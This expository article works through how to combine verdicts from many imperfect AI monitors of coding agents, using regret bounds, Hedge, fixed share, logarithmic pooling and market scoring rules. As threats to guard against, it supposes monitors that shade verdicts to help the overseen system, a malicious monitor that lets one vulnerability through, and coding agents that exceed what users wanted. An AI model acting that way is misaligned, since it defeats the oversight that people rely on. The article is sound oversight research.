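# Combining many imperfect AI overseers with regret guarantees

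## The problem of combining unreliable overseers

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems when people cannot fully check their work because there is too much of it or it is too hard. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the aim as enabling weaker but trustworthy systems to constrain stronger ones. The weaker systems may be people, smaller models or ensembles of imperfect evaluators. Often they are other AIs. The wiki entry *Scalable Oversight* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, describes groups of weaker AIs supervising a stronger one. Such a group produces many verdicts, and someone has to choose how to combine them into a single decision.

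The need is plainest in software, where coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little human help) produce more than anyone can read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer that OpenAI trained. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside the company. In a second OpenAI tool, a separate agent approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this separate agent approved 99.1% of real requests and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which a coding agent went further than its user wanted, letting roughly one in ten of those cases through.

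Here, an *overseer* is any AI monitor, critic or judge that gives a verdict or score on the output of another AI, the *overseen system*. The usual reason for having several overseers is that they make different mistakes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave 18 language models 2,458 pieces of AI work, each with one specific requirement, and asked whether the work met it. On coding tasks, a different model came first in each of the four categories of requirement. The errors of three of the strongest judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7) overlapped by only about 21% on coding and 16% on research reports. When one of them was wrong, another was often right, so a good enough rule for combining them could in principle pick the right one.

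In our running example, an AI system writes 10,000 code changes for a company, and ten AI monitors read each change and vote to pass or block it. The company does not know which monitors are reliable. An *aggregator*, the rule that turns the ten votes into one decision, then passes or blocks the change. For some changes, the company also pays for an *audit*, a costly and more trusted check that reveals whether the decision was right. Auditing every change would take too much work. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label their benchmark, or about twelve minutes a case, and at that rate one person would need a full working year to audit 10,000 changes.

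### Why a majority vote gives no guarantee

The simplest aggregator is a majority vote, which is appealing because it can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose each of the ten monitors has an 80% chance of voting to block a harmful change, independently of the others. The chance that at least six vote to block it is then 97%. But if each monitor has only a 40% chance, the panel's chance of blocking the change falls to 17%, which is worse than any single monitor's. Whether a majority vote helps therefore depends on how reliable the monitors are, which the company does not know.

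Majority voting can also fail when monitors differ in accuracy. If two monitors each catch 95% of harmful changes and the other eight each catch 40%, all independently, a six-vote majority catches only 38%. The company would catch 95% by following either of the good monitors alone, if it knew which they were. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) similarly notes that inaccurate AI checkers of spatial layouts can cancel out good ones when accuracy varies a lot across the panel.

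In experiments, majority voting has both helped and hurt. Peng and colleagues had six models judge the same coding requirement up to nine times each and took the majority of each model's own answers. Five of the models scored between 0.6 and 4.0 points higher with nine votes than with one. The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, lost 3.6 points. That model was usually wrong on about a fifth of the requirements, and there more votes made a wrong verdict more likely. Its share of correct verdicts on those requirements fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three and zero with nine. The zero is true by construction, since the same nine runs determined which requirements counted as "usually wrong", so the drop in the overall score is better evidence. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that voting barely changed the accuracy of a small model that did worse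 than a coin flip on a deliberately tricky benchmark. Five votes raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, largely because its errors repeated from one vote to the next.

The natural fix is to give better monitors more weight. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that, for this to be the best possible rule, the weights must be accurate and the judges' errors must be independent once the true answer is fixed. The paper argues that independence is often implausible for language models because they share training data, architectures and prompt templates.

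Accurate weights are also hard to get because an overseer's reliability depends on the task. No judge came first on every dataset in Yang and colleagues' tests. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding work, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements, and more permissive on research reports.

Reliability also changes over time. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, kept a set of machine-learning research proposals and the scoring prompt fixed and changed only the version of the judge model. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. It still wrote a tailored justification for each proposal, so a casual reader would not have noticed the problem from the text. The same judge could still tell good from bad in code review. The update from Qwen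 3.5 to 3.6 made that judge more lenient. Gemma's update seemed to make its judge stricter on purpose-built test items, but most of the effect disappeared on the wider pool.

Even if a company measures its ten monitors carefully in January and sets their weights accordingly, those weights could be wrong by March without the company knowing. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a provider can alter a judge's scoring through a silent prompt or policy update, and proposes re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled items to detect the change. The company wants an aggregator that uses audits like this to keep revising each monitor's weight, and some assurance about how badly the aggregator can perform.

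### What a mistake costs

Any such assurance needs a measure of failure. The aggregator can make two kinds of error: a *miss*, when it passes a harmful change, and a *false alarm*, when it blocks a harmless one. *Oversight loss* is the total cost of both:

$$L = c_{\text{miss}} \times (\text{harmful changes passed}) + c_{\text{alarm}} \times (\text{harmless changes blocked})$$

Plain accuracy is a poor substitute because harm is rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from the company's own tests. If 100 of the 10,000 changes in the running example are harmful, an aggregator that passes every change is right 99% of the time.

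How heavily to weigh each kind of error depends on what the overseer is for. Trębacz and colleagues, in their 2025 account of the code reviewer, weigh the expected saving from a correct finding against the time a person spends verifying it and the damage from a false alarm. For a reviewer that developers use every day, they prioritize avoiding false alarms and accept some missed bugs, because people bypass a noisy tool. For the automated checks that OpenAI runs while training a model to write code, they prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible and tolerate more false alarms.

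The choice can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and one monitor rarely objects while the other objects often.

| | Harmful changes passed (of 100) | Harmless changes blocked (of 9,900) | Loss if a miss costs 1 | Loss if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 20 | 50 | 70 | 2,050 |
| Monitor B | 5 | 400 | 405 | 900 |

If misses and false alarms count equally, Monitor A has a much lower loss than Monitor B, whose loss is even higher than the 100 from passing everything. If each miss adds 100 to the loss, Monitor B's loss is less than half of Monitor A's, and passing everything gives a loss of 10,000. The monitors' ranking reverses when each miss adds about 23. The company therefore has to set the loss for each kind of error before the aggregator starts learning, because these values determine which monitor it learns to rely on.

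### The argument in five premises

Online learning, a branch of machine learning, studies algorithms that decide one case at a time and update after each. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) covers a problem very close to the company's, called "learning with expert advice". An *expert* is any source of advice, which here means an overseer. The aggregator gives each expert a weight and lowers the weights of those that do badly, as in the Hedge algorithm. Its performance is measured against a *comparator*, a fixed overseer or fixed combination of overseers, usually the one that turns out best in hindsight. *Regret* is the aggregator's total loss minus the comparator's total loss on the same cases.

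It follows from the definition that

$$\text{aggregator's loss} = \text{comparator's loss} + \text{regret}.$$

If Monitor B is the best of the ten and each miss counts as a loss of 100, the aggregator's oversight loss is 900 plus its regret. Online learning provides algorithms with a proven upper bound on regret. Concluding from this that the company's losses also have a low upper bound requires five premises.

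1. **The aggregator observes true losses.** After each case it learns what each overseer's verdict would have cost, and the figure is correct.
2. **Overseers report what they believe.** A monitor whose own analysis points to a hidden vulnerability votes to block the change. It does not shade its verdict to gain influence or to help the overseen system.
3. **Some overseer in the panel, or some fixed combination, does well.** Its total oversight loss over the 10,000 changes is low.
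4. **The cases would have been the same whichever overseer the aggregator had followed.** Had the company relied on Monitor B from the start, the overseen system would have written the same 10,000 changes.
5. **Each loss is bounded and repairable.** No single mistake costs more than a known maximum, and the company can recover from it, so it makes sense to add losses up and judge the total.

Add an algorithm with low regret, and the conclusion is that total oversight loss will be low.

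The regret theorem uses only part of this list. Orabona's version assumes that the losses of all the experts become visible after each round (the "observes" in premise 1) and that no loss exceeds a known size (the "bounded" in premise 5). The first assumption is easier to meet than it looks because the company has all ten votes on file, so one audit that finds a change harmful determines every monitor's loss. Orabona's bound is proportional to the largest possible loss on a single case, so raising the loss for a miss from 1 to 100 makes the bound 100 times looser.

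The theorem assumes little else. The monitors' errors need not be independent, and their reliability can change over time. An adversary may even choose the losses, provided it cannot see in advance the random draw that determines which monitor the aggregator follows on the current case. This makes the theorem attractive where majority voting fails because errors are not independent or reliability is not constant.

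The theorem is true without the other premises, but they make its conclusion useful. Premise 1 says "true" because the theorem applies to whatever numbers go into it, so if the audits are wrong, the aggregator has low regret measured in wrong numbers. The theorem also takes the verdicts as given, so premise 2 is needed because a comparator made of dishonest verdicts may do much worse than the same monitors could have done with honest ones. Without premise 3, the guarantee can be useless. If all ten monitors pass every change, an aggregator that copies them has zero regret and, at a miss cost of 100, an oversight loss of 10,000.

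Premise 4 concerns what the comparison means. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, observe that when an adversary reacts to the learner's past choices, ordinary regret compares the learner with something that could never have happened. It assumes the learner made different choices while the adversary still responded to the original ones. For the company, Monitor B's 900 would be its loss on changes written for an aggregator that mostly followed another monitor, not the loss from actually relying on Monitor B.

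A low total is good news only if the "repairable" half of premise 5 holds. The essay *low stakes alignment* describes a system that may behave poorly for a while when its inputs change. If each decision matters little and retraining continues, the total cost of adapting stays small, and the essay notes that this formally resembles an online regret bound. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers the case where some mistakes can't be repaired. It points out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially learn by trying all possible behaviours. For the company, that would include trusting a bad monitor long enough to find out that it is bad, and letting through whatever it approves in the meantime.

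## Regret, and the algorithms that keep it low

Suppose for now that every mistake costs 1, whether it is a miss or a false alarm. Let $\ell_{t,i}$ be the loss from monitor $i$'s verdict on change $t$: 0 if the verdict is right and 1 if it is wrong. On each change, the aggregator picks one monitor at random and does what that monitor recommends. If it picks monitor $i$ with probability $p_{t,i}$, its expected loss on that change is $\hat\ell_t=\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}$. With $N$ monitors and $T$ changes, its regret is

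$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\ell_t-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}.$$

The second sum is the comparator's loss, which is the total loss of whichever monitor turns out best. An algorithm is *no-regret* if $R_T/T$ tends to zero for every sequence of losses, so in the long run its average loss is no worse than the best monitor's.

Regret compares the aggregator with a monitor rather than with perfection because, as Elad Hazan explains in his textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), no algorithm can guarantee fewer than $T/2$ mistakes in the worst case. The right answers might be coin flips that nobody can predict. Unlike an absolute guarantee, a relative one needs no assumptions about how good the monitors are.

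### From one perfect monitor to weighted votes

The easiest case is a panel in which one monitor never errs, but the company doesn't know which. The company can follow the majority of the monitors that have made no mistakes so far. Each time that majority is wrong, the company can rule out at least half of them. Brânzei and Peres (2018), in *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*, note that this rule, known as halving, makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes with $N$ monitors. With ten monitors, that is at most three mistakes, however many changes the company reviews. They also derive the best randomized rule, which for ten monitors makes 1.625 mistakes on average in the worst case.

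Halving breaks down when no monitor is perfect. A monitor that errs once in 10,000 changes leaves the list for good, and eventually the list may be empty. The weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, lowers a monitor's weight after a mistake and keeps it on the panel. Each monitor starts with weight 1. The aggregator adds up the weight behind "pass" and the weight behind "block", follows the heavier side, and then multiplies the weight of every monitor that was wrong by $1-\varepsilon$. Hazan's textbook proves that the aggregator's mistakes $M$ satisfy

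$$M\le 2(1+\varepsilon)M_i+\frac{2\ln N}{\varepsilon}$$

for every monitor $i$, where $M_i$ is that monitor's number of mistakes. If the best of ten monitors errs 500 times, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ is about 0.07 and the bound is about 1,136 mistakes.

That is more than twice the best monitor's total, and no deterministic rule can guarantee less than twice. Hazan's argument uses two monitors, one that always passes and one that always blocks. An adversary who knows the rule can predict each decision and choose a change that makes it wrong. The aggregator then errs all $T$ times, while one of the two monitors errs at most $T/2$ times. Randomness removes the factor of two, because the adversary can't predict the decision if the aggregator follows each monitor with probability proportional to its weight. The bound on expected mistakes becomes $(1+\varepsilon)M_i+\ln N/\varepsilon$, or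 about 568 in the same example.

### Hedge

Hedge extends the randomized rule from mistakes to losses of any size between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook by Aleksandrs Slivkins, credits it to Littlestone and Warmuth's paper and to a 1997 paper by Freund and Schapire. Every monitor starts with weight $w_{1,i}=1$. On each change, the aggregator does two things:

$$p_{t,i}=\frac{w_{t,i}}{\sum_j w_{t,j}},\qquad w_{t+1,i}=w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}.$$

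The first formula sets the chance of following each monitor, and the second updates the weights once the losses are known. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much a loss reduces a weight. A monitor's weight after $t$ changes is $e^{-\eta\times\text{(its total loss)}}$, so the order of its mistakes doesn't affect it.

In this example, three monitors judge one change per round for three rounds, with $\eta=\ln 2\approx0.69$, so each mistake halves the weight of the monitor that made it. The first change is harmful and only Monitor 1 blocks it. The second is harmless and only Monitor 3 blocks it. The third is harmful and only Monitor 1 passes it.

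| Change | Chance of following monitors 1, 2, 3 | Their losses | Aggregator's expected loss | Weights afterwards | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 7/4 |
| 3 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 1, 0, 0 | 4/7 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 5/4 |

The aggregator's expected loss adds up to about 1.49. Monitors 1 and 2 each lost 1, so its regret is about 0.49.

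The proof relies on the last column. When the aggregator's expected loss is large, the sum of the weights falls a lot. For example, an expected loss of 2/3 on the first change cut the sum by a third. But the sum can never fall below the weight of the best monitor, which stays high if that monitor does well. The aggregator's loss therefore can't be much larger than the best monitor's.

### Proof of the bound

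Let $W_t$ be the sum of the weights just before change $t$, so $W_1=N$. Let $\hat L$ be the aggregator's total expected loss and $L^*$ the best monitor's total loss.

1. By the update rule, the sum shrinks on change $t$ by the factor $W_{t+1}/W_t=\sum_i p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{t,i}}$.
2. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about averages of exponentials, puts a ceiling on this factor. For losses between 0 and 1, it is at most $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t+\eta^2/8}$.
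3. Multiplying the factors for all $T$ changes gives $W_{T+1}\le N\,e^{-\eta\hat L+\eta^2T/8}$.
4. The sum is at least as large as the best monitor's own weight, so $W_{T+1}\ge e^{-\eta L^*}$.
5. Combining steps 3 and 4, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\hat L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the price of not knowing at the start which monitor is good, and it shrinks if the aggregator learns faster. The second is the price of overreacting to individual losses, and it grows if the aggregator learns faster. The two are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives

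$$R_T\le\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

This theorem comes from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 book *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it. Yevgeny Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a more elementary proof that replaces Hoeffding's lemma with $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, but the resulting bound is twice as large.

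For ten monitors and 10,000 changes, the best learning rate is about 0.043, so each mistake cuts a monitor's weight by about 4%. The company then expects at most 107 more mistakes than if it had followed the best monitor from the start, or about one extra per hundred changes. This bound on the regret grows slowly as monitors are added, because it depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. With a thousand monitors it would be 186. If the company doesn't know in advance how many changes there will be, it can lower the learning rate as it goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for that version, which is 152 for ten monitors and 10,000 changes.

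No other algorithm can guarantee much lower regret than Hedge. If all ten monitors flip coins, any aggregator will average 5,000 mistakes, while the luckiest monitor will average about 4,923, so the expected regret is about 77 whatever the aggregator does. Seldin's textbook cites a theorem that this gap approaches $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ as $N$ and $T$ grow, which is exactly Hedge's upper bound.

### A better bound when one monitor is good

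Coin-flipping monitors are the hard case, and a company's monitors would hopefully be better. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) calls the square-root bound pessimistic in many cases. On easier problems, following whichever expert has the lowest loss so far can keep regret below a constant, but that rule has no guarantee against an adversary.

Hedge has a tighter guarantee of its own when the best monitor's loss is small. The proof changes only at step 2, where a different inequality, $e^{-\eta x}\le1-(1-e^{-\eta})x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, replaces Hoeffding's lemma. The result, which Brânzei and Peres take from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book, is often called a *small-loss bound*:

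$$\hat L\le\frac{\eta L^*+\ln N}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

If the best of ten monitors errs 500 times and the company sets $\eta$ to about 0.095, the right-hand side is about 550, so the aggregator makes at most about 50 extra mistakes. This learning rate depends on $L^*$, which the company can't know in advance, but a bad guess needn't raise the bound much. With the rate of 0.043 from the worst-case analysis, the small-loss formula still limits the excess to about 66. If one monitor is perfect and $\eta$ is very large, the formula gives $\ln 10\approx2.3$ expected mistakes, close to what halving achieves.

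Neither bound limits when the extra mistakes happen. An aggregator that has matched the best monitor for 9,000 changes could make 100 extra mistakes in the next 100 changes without violating the worst-case bound. Both bounds also assume that the company audits every change and so learns every monitor's loss on it. With fewer audits, the regret bounds are higher.

### When a miss costs 100

If a miss adds 100 to the loss and a false alarm adds 1, the worst-case regret bound rises from 107 to 10,730, because it is proportional to the largest possible loss on a single case. Monitor B from the earlier example had a loss of 900, so if it is the best of the ten, the guarantee is a total loss of at most 11,630. That limit is higher than the loss of 10,000 the company would incur by passing every change unread.

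The bound is this loose because it allows for a loss of 100 on each of the 10,000 changes, though only 100 are harmful. The small-loss bound is tighter when large losses are this rare. Dividing all losses by 100 rescales them to between 0 and 1, and Monitor B's total becomes 9. With $\eta\approx0.64$, the formula gives about 17.1, or 1,710 in the original units. At this $\eta$, a miss cuts a monitor's weight by 47% and a false alarm cuts it by 0.6%. The guarantee of 1,710 is less than twice Monitor B's loss and far below the loss from passing everything, so this is the relevant bound for a company that expects harm to be rare.

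Even with a perfect monitor on the panel, the formula still allows an expected loss of $100\times\ln10\approx230$, or 2.3 misses, while the aggregator learns which monitor is reliable. That may be tolerable for ordinary bugs, but for a change that could do lasting damage, the company would want a limit on the misses themselves, which regret bounds don't provide.

Regret also leaves out errors that all the monitors share. Suppose 40 of the 100 harmful changes contain a kind of vulnerability that none of the ten monitors can recognize. Those changes add 4,000 to every monitor's loss and 4,000 to the aggregator's, so they cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other. Reweighting the monitors can't catch these changes, since all ten recommend passing them.

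### Stronger comparators

One response is to compare the aggregator with something better than a single monitor. The proof above doesn't depend on where the advice comes from, so any fixed rule that turns the ten votes into a verdict can count as an expert with its own weight. The bound then contains the logarithm of the number of rules instead of $\ln 10$.

Take committees. Ten monitors form 1,023 possible committees, each of which can decide by majority vote, with a tie counting as a vote to block. Running Hedge over all 1,023 raises the bound from 107 to 186, and the company is then competing with the best committee, whatever the pattern of errors that made it the best. The same calculation gives a price for two other comparators:

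| Comparator | Number of alternatives | Most extra losses in 10,000 changes (a mistake costs 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 10 | 107 |
| Best committee, one vote each | 1,023 | 186 |
| Best order of preference, when monitors may abstain | 3.6 million | 275 |
| Best sequence of monitors, with three switches | about $10^{15}$ | 417 |

These additions to the bound are small compared with the number of mistakes a better comparator might avoid. A committee that makes 300 mistakes when the best monitor makes 500 easily justifies adding 79 to the bound. The difficulty with the longer lists is computation, since nobody can store $10^{15}$ weights.

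#### Weighted averages

Many monitors can report a probability of harm instead of a vote, and the company can take a weighted average of these forecasts. There are infinitely many weightings, so a regret bound that depends on their number no longer works. But if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the forecasts' losses, other algorithms can keep regret low relative to the best fixed weights.

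An average of several forecasts can have a lower expected loss than any of them. Suppose two monitors are always certain and always disagree, and each is right half the time. If the loss is the squared distance between forecast and truth, each monitor has an average loss of 0.5 per change, while the average of their forecasts, 50%, has a loss of 0.25. Neyman and Roughgarden (2023) report in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that standard algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt T$ against the best weights when losses are convex and bounded. For *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, regret against the best weighted average can grow as slowly as $\ln T$.

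#### Logarithmic pooling

Averaging probabilities can bury strong evidence. If one monitor gives a 0.1% chance of harm and another gives 50%, the plain average is about 25%, even though the second monitor may simply have no information. Neyman and Roughgarden study *logarithmic pooling*, which averages the logarithms of the odds. If monitor $i$ gives outcome $j$ probability $p^i_j$ and has weight $w_i$, the pooled probability is

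$$p^*_j(w)=c(w)\prod_i\left(p^i_j\right)^{w_i},$$

where $c(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights, the pooled forecast in the example is about 3%. In another of their examples there are three possible outcomes. One expert nearly rules out the first, another nearly rules out the second, and each splits the rest of its probability evenly. The pool gives the third outcome about 95%.

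The same sensitivity makes a guarantee impossible against an unrestricted adversary. With two monitors, one must have at least half the weight on the first change. The adversary makes that monitor assign harm a probability of $e^{-T}$ and the other assign it 50%, then makes the change harmful. The pooled forecast's log loss is at least about $T/2$, or 5,000 in the running example, while the other monitor's is only 0.7. If the other monitor is perfect from then on, the aggregator can never make up the difference.

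Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require the experts to be *calibrated*. If a monitor gives each of many changes a 10% chance of harm, 10% of them must be harmful. The adversary still controls how the experts' forecasts are correlated. With calibrated experts, their algorithm has expected regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$ against the best weights in hindsight. The result also holds for roughly calibrated monitors, as long as none understates the probability of an outcome by more than a constant factor.

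The full bound also grows with the number of experts and outcomes. For ten monitors and 10,000 changes, it exceeds 30,000 before including an unstated constant, while a forecast of 1% on every change would have a total log loss of only about 560. The theorem is therefore useful to the company only over much longer runs. Its condition is also demanding, because it fails for a malicious monitor that reports almost no risk for the one vulnerability it wants to let through, which is the case where pooling does the most damage. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor may not be useful, since a constant forecast of 1% is perfectly calibrated when 100 of 10,000 changes are harmful.

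#### Monitors that abstain

Some monitors are specialists. One might read only Python, or only changes to login code, and it shouldn't be penalized for changes it never judged. Orabona covers this case under the name *sleeping experts*. The aggregator receives a list of the awake experts at the start of each round, and its regret against an expert counts only the rounds when that expert was awake. At least one expert must be awake in every round, which the company can ensure by adding a default monitor that blocks everything.

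*MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a simple way to adapt an ordinary algorithm to monitors that sometimes abstain: the update treats an abstaining monitor as if it had given the aggregator's own answer. The two losses are then equal, so the round adds nothing to the regret against that monitor. The company therefore keeps the same regret bound of 107 against every monitor, counted over the cases that monitor judged.

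A bound of 107 extra mistakes is a weak guarantee for a monitor that judged only 400 changes. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more natural target, regret on the order of the square root of the number of rounds when the expert was awake. For this monitor, that would be around 20, up to constants and logarithmic factors. One way to reach this target is to give each expert its own learning rate. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven, 2014) uses this approach and extends it to experts that report their confidence, with a regret bound that scales with each expert's confidence.

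The company might also want to compete with the best order of preference, for example following the Python specialist if it is awake, otherwise the login specialist, and so on down the list. *Dying Experts* (Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta, 2019) cites several results suggesting that the best possible regret against this comparator is computationally hard to achieve when an adversary decides which monitors sleep. Ten monitors have 3.6 million orderings, which a computer can handle, but twenty have more than $10^{18}$. The paper gives efficient algorithms for the special case where a monitor that goes to sleep never wakes up. That case fits a company that retires old monitors better than one with specialists.

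#### A best monitor that changes

A single best monitor is a poor comparator if an update in March ruins the one that was best in January. Hedge reacts slowly to such a change. At a learning rate of 0.043, a monitor with 500 more mistakes than the leader has about half a billionth of the leader's weight. If the leader then deteriorates, it must make 500 more mistakes than the other monitor before their weights are equal.

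The *fixed share* algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, solves this with one extra step. After each Hedge update, it takes a small fraction of every monitor's weight and shares it out among the panel. No monitor's weight can then fall so low that it takes hundreds of changes to recover. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{ST\ln(NT/S)}$ when the comparator may use a different expert in each of $S$ periods, and no algorithm can improve on this in general. With four periods, the bound for the running example is close to the 417 in the table, and fixed share needs only ten weights to achieve it.

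For log loss and similar losses on probability forecasts, the regret added by allowing switches is much lower. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) puts it on the order of $S\ln(T/S)$, which is about 31 for four periods, up to a constant. A company that can't say how many switches to expect can instead aim for low regret on every stretch of consecutive changes. *On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2022) describes algorithms whose regret on any stretch grows with the square root of its length, times a logarithmic factor.

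### Learning a committee of language models

Liu and Etesami (2025) apply these ideas to language models in *Online Mixture of Experts*. They observe that traditional methods converge to the best single expert, although a committee may do better. They propose two algorithms that learn which committee to use.

*Successive expert elimination* gives every committee member one vote. It estimates each expert's accuracy, with a margin of error that shrinks with more evidence. When it is clear from the data that one expert is more accurate than another, the algorithm checks whether the committee would be more accurate without the weaker experts, and drops them if so. If experts err independently, the best committee always consists of the few most accurate experts, which makes the search fast. Regret is of order $N\ln T/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference in accuracy between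 any two experts.

The other algorithm, *weighted majority voting*, keeps every expert. In each round it makes an optimistic estimate of each expert's accuracy and solves an optimization problem to find the voting weights that would make the vote most accurate. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{NT\ln T}$, under a technical assumption about how errors in the estimates add up. Without that assumption, the proven bound grows by a factor of about $2^N$, or 1,024 for ten monitors.

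Both guarantees need stronger assumptions than Hedge's does. The questions must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each expert must have a fixed accuracy that differs from everyone else's. This rules out an adversary and a monitor whose accuracy changes after an update. Liu and Etesami also assume independent errors, though they argue that their guarantees still hold when errors are correlated because the algorithms use only individual accuracies. This seems too strong. If three experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they always err together. The individual accuracies are the same in both cases, so low regret according to the formula need not mean that the algorithm has found the committee that performs best in practice. Hedge over all 1,023 committees avoids this problem because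 it scores each committee on its actual decisions.

The experiments used nine open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as experts. The models answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions) over roughly 10,000 rounds. Both algorithms had much lower regret than the baselines. On GSM8K with all nine models, weighted voting reached 92.7% accuracy with a regret of 587, while the zooming algorithm, a general-purpose baseline, reached 60.4% with a regret of 3,443.

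The comparison that matters for oversight is with the best single model, and here the results are less impressive:

| Test | Best single model, phi-4 | Best committee found by the authors' formula | Accuracy the algorithm reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, nine models, weighted voting | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| CommonsenseQA, nine models, elimination | 78.9% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| BoolQ, nine models, weighted voting | 71.6% | 76.3% | 67.5% |

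On GSM8K, the committee did no better than phi-4 alone. On BoolQ, a better committee existed according to the formula, but the algorithm ended up about four points below phi-4. On CommonsenseQA, the committee gained 1.6 points, but this gain may not be real. In a run with only three candidates, the best "committee" was a single model with an accuracy of 81.0%, higher than phi-4's separately measured 78.9%. Differences of two points could therefore come from the measurement method.

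So the algorithms quickly learned which models were reliable, but Liu and Etesami don't show that voting consistently added anything beyond that. One reason may be that phi-4 was far ahead on mathematics, where the next-best model scored 79.5% and most of the others scored below 50%. A panel of similarly strong models that make different mistakes would be a fairer test of voting. The experiments also had an answer key, so the algorithms could score every model after every question, whereas a company reviewing code would have to pay for an audit each time to get that feedback.

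## Market makers as a way to combine critics

With Hedge, the company scores every monitor after each audit and sets the weights itself, whereas in a prediction market the overseers place bets. A critic, meaning an overseer that looks for faults, can buy shares that pay 1 if a code change turns out to be harmful, and the company reads the share price as the probability of harm. A critic with evidence that the price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

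With only ten critics, a buyer may not find a seller. The economist Robin Hanson solved this with an automatic *market maker*, a program that always quotes a price and accepts every trade. His pricing rule is called the *logarithmic market scoring rule*.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, set out the mathematics. Suppose there are $n$ possible outcomes and critics hold $q_i$ shares in outcome $i$. The market maker keeps track of the money with a cost function,

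$$C(q)=b\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{q_i/b}.$$

A critic whose trade changes the holdings from $q$ to $q'$ pays $C(q')-C(q)$. The price of outcome $i$ is the rate at which the cost rises as a critic buys more of it:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

The prices always add up to 1. The number $b$ sets how much money it takes to move them.

Suppose $b=100$ and there are two outcomes, "harmful" and "harmless". Nobody holds any shares yet, so each price is 50%. Critic 1 believes the change has an 80% chance of being harmful and buys "harmful" shares until their price reaches 80%. Critic 2 then puts the chance at 40% and buys "harmless" shares until the price of "harmful" falls to 40%.

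| | Price of "harmful" afterwards | Amount paid | Profit if harmful | Profit if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 buys 138.6 "harmful" shares | 80% | 91.6 | +47.0 | −91.6 |
| Critic 2 buys 179.2 "harmless" shares | 40% | 69.3 | −69.3 | +109.9 |
| Market maker | | | +22.3 | −18.2 |

A critic that moves the price of the true outcome from $p$ to $p'$ makes a profit of $b\ln(p'/p)$. Because this is a proper scoring rule, a critic that trades once maximizes its expected profit by moving the price to its own belief. Critic 1 expects a profit of 19.3 from moving the price to 80%, compared with 16.7 from moving it to 70% and 14.8 from moving it to 90%.

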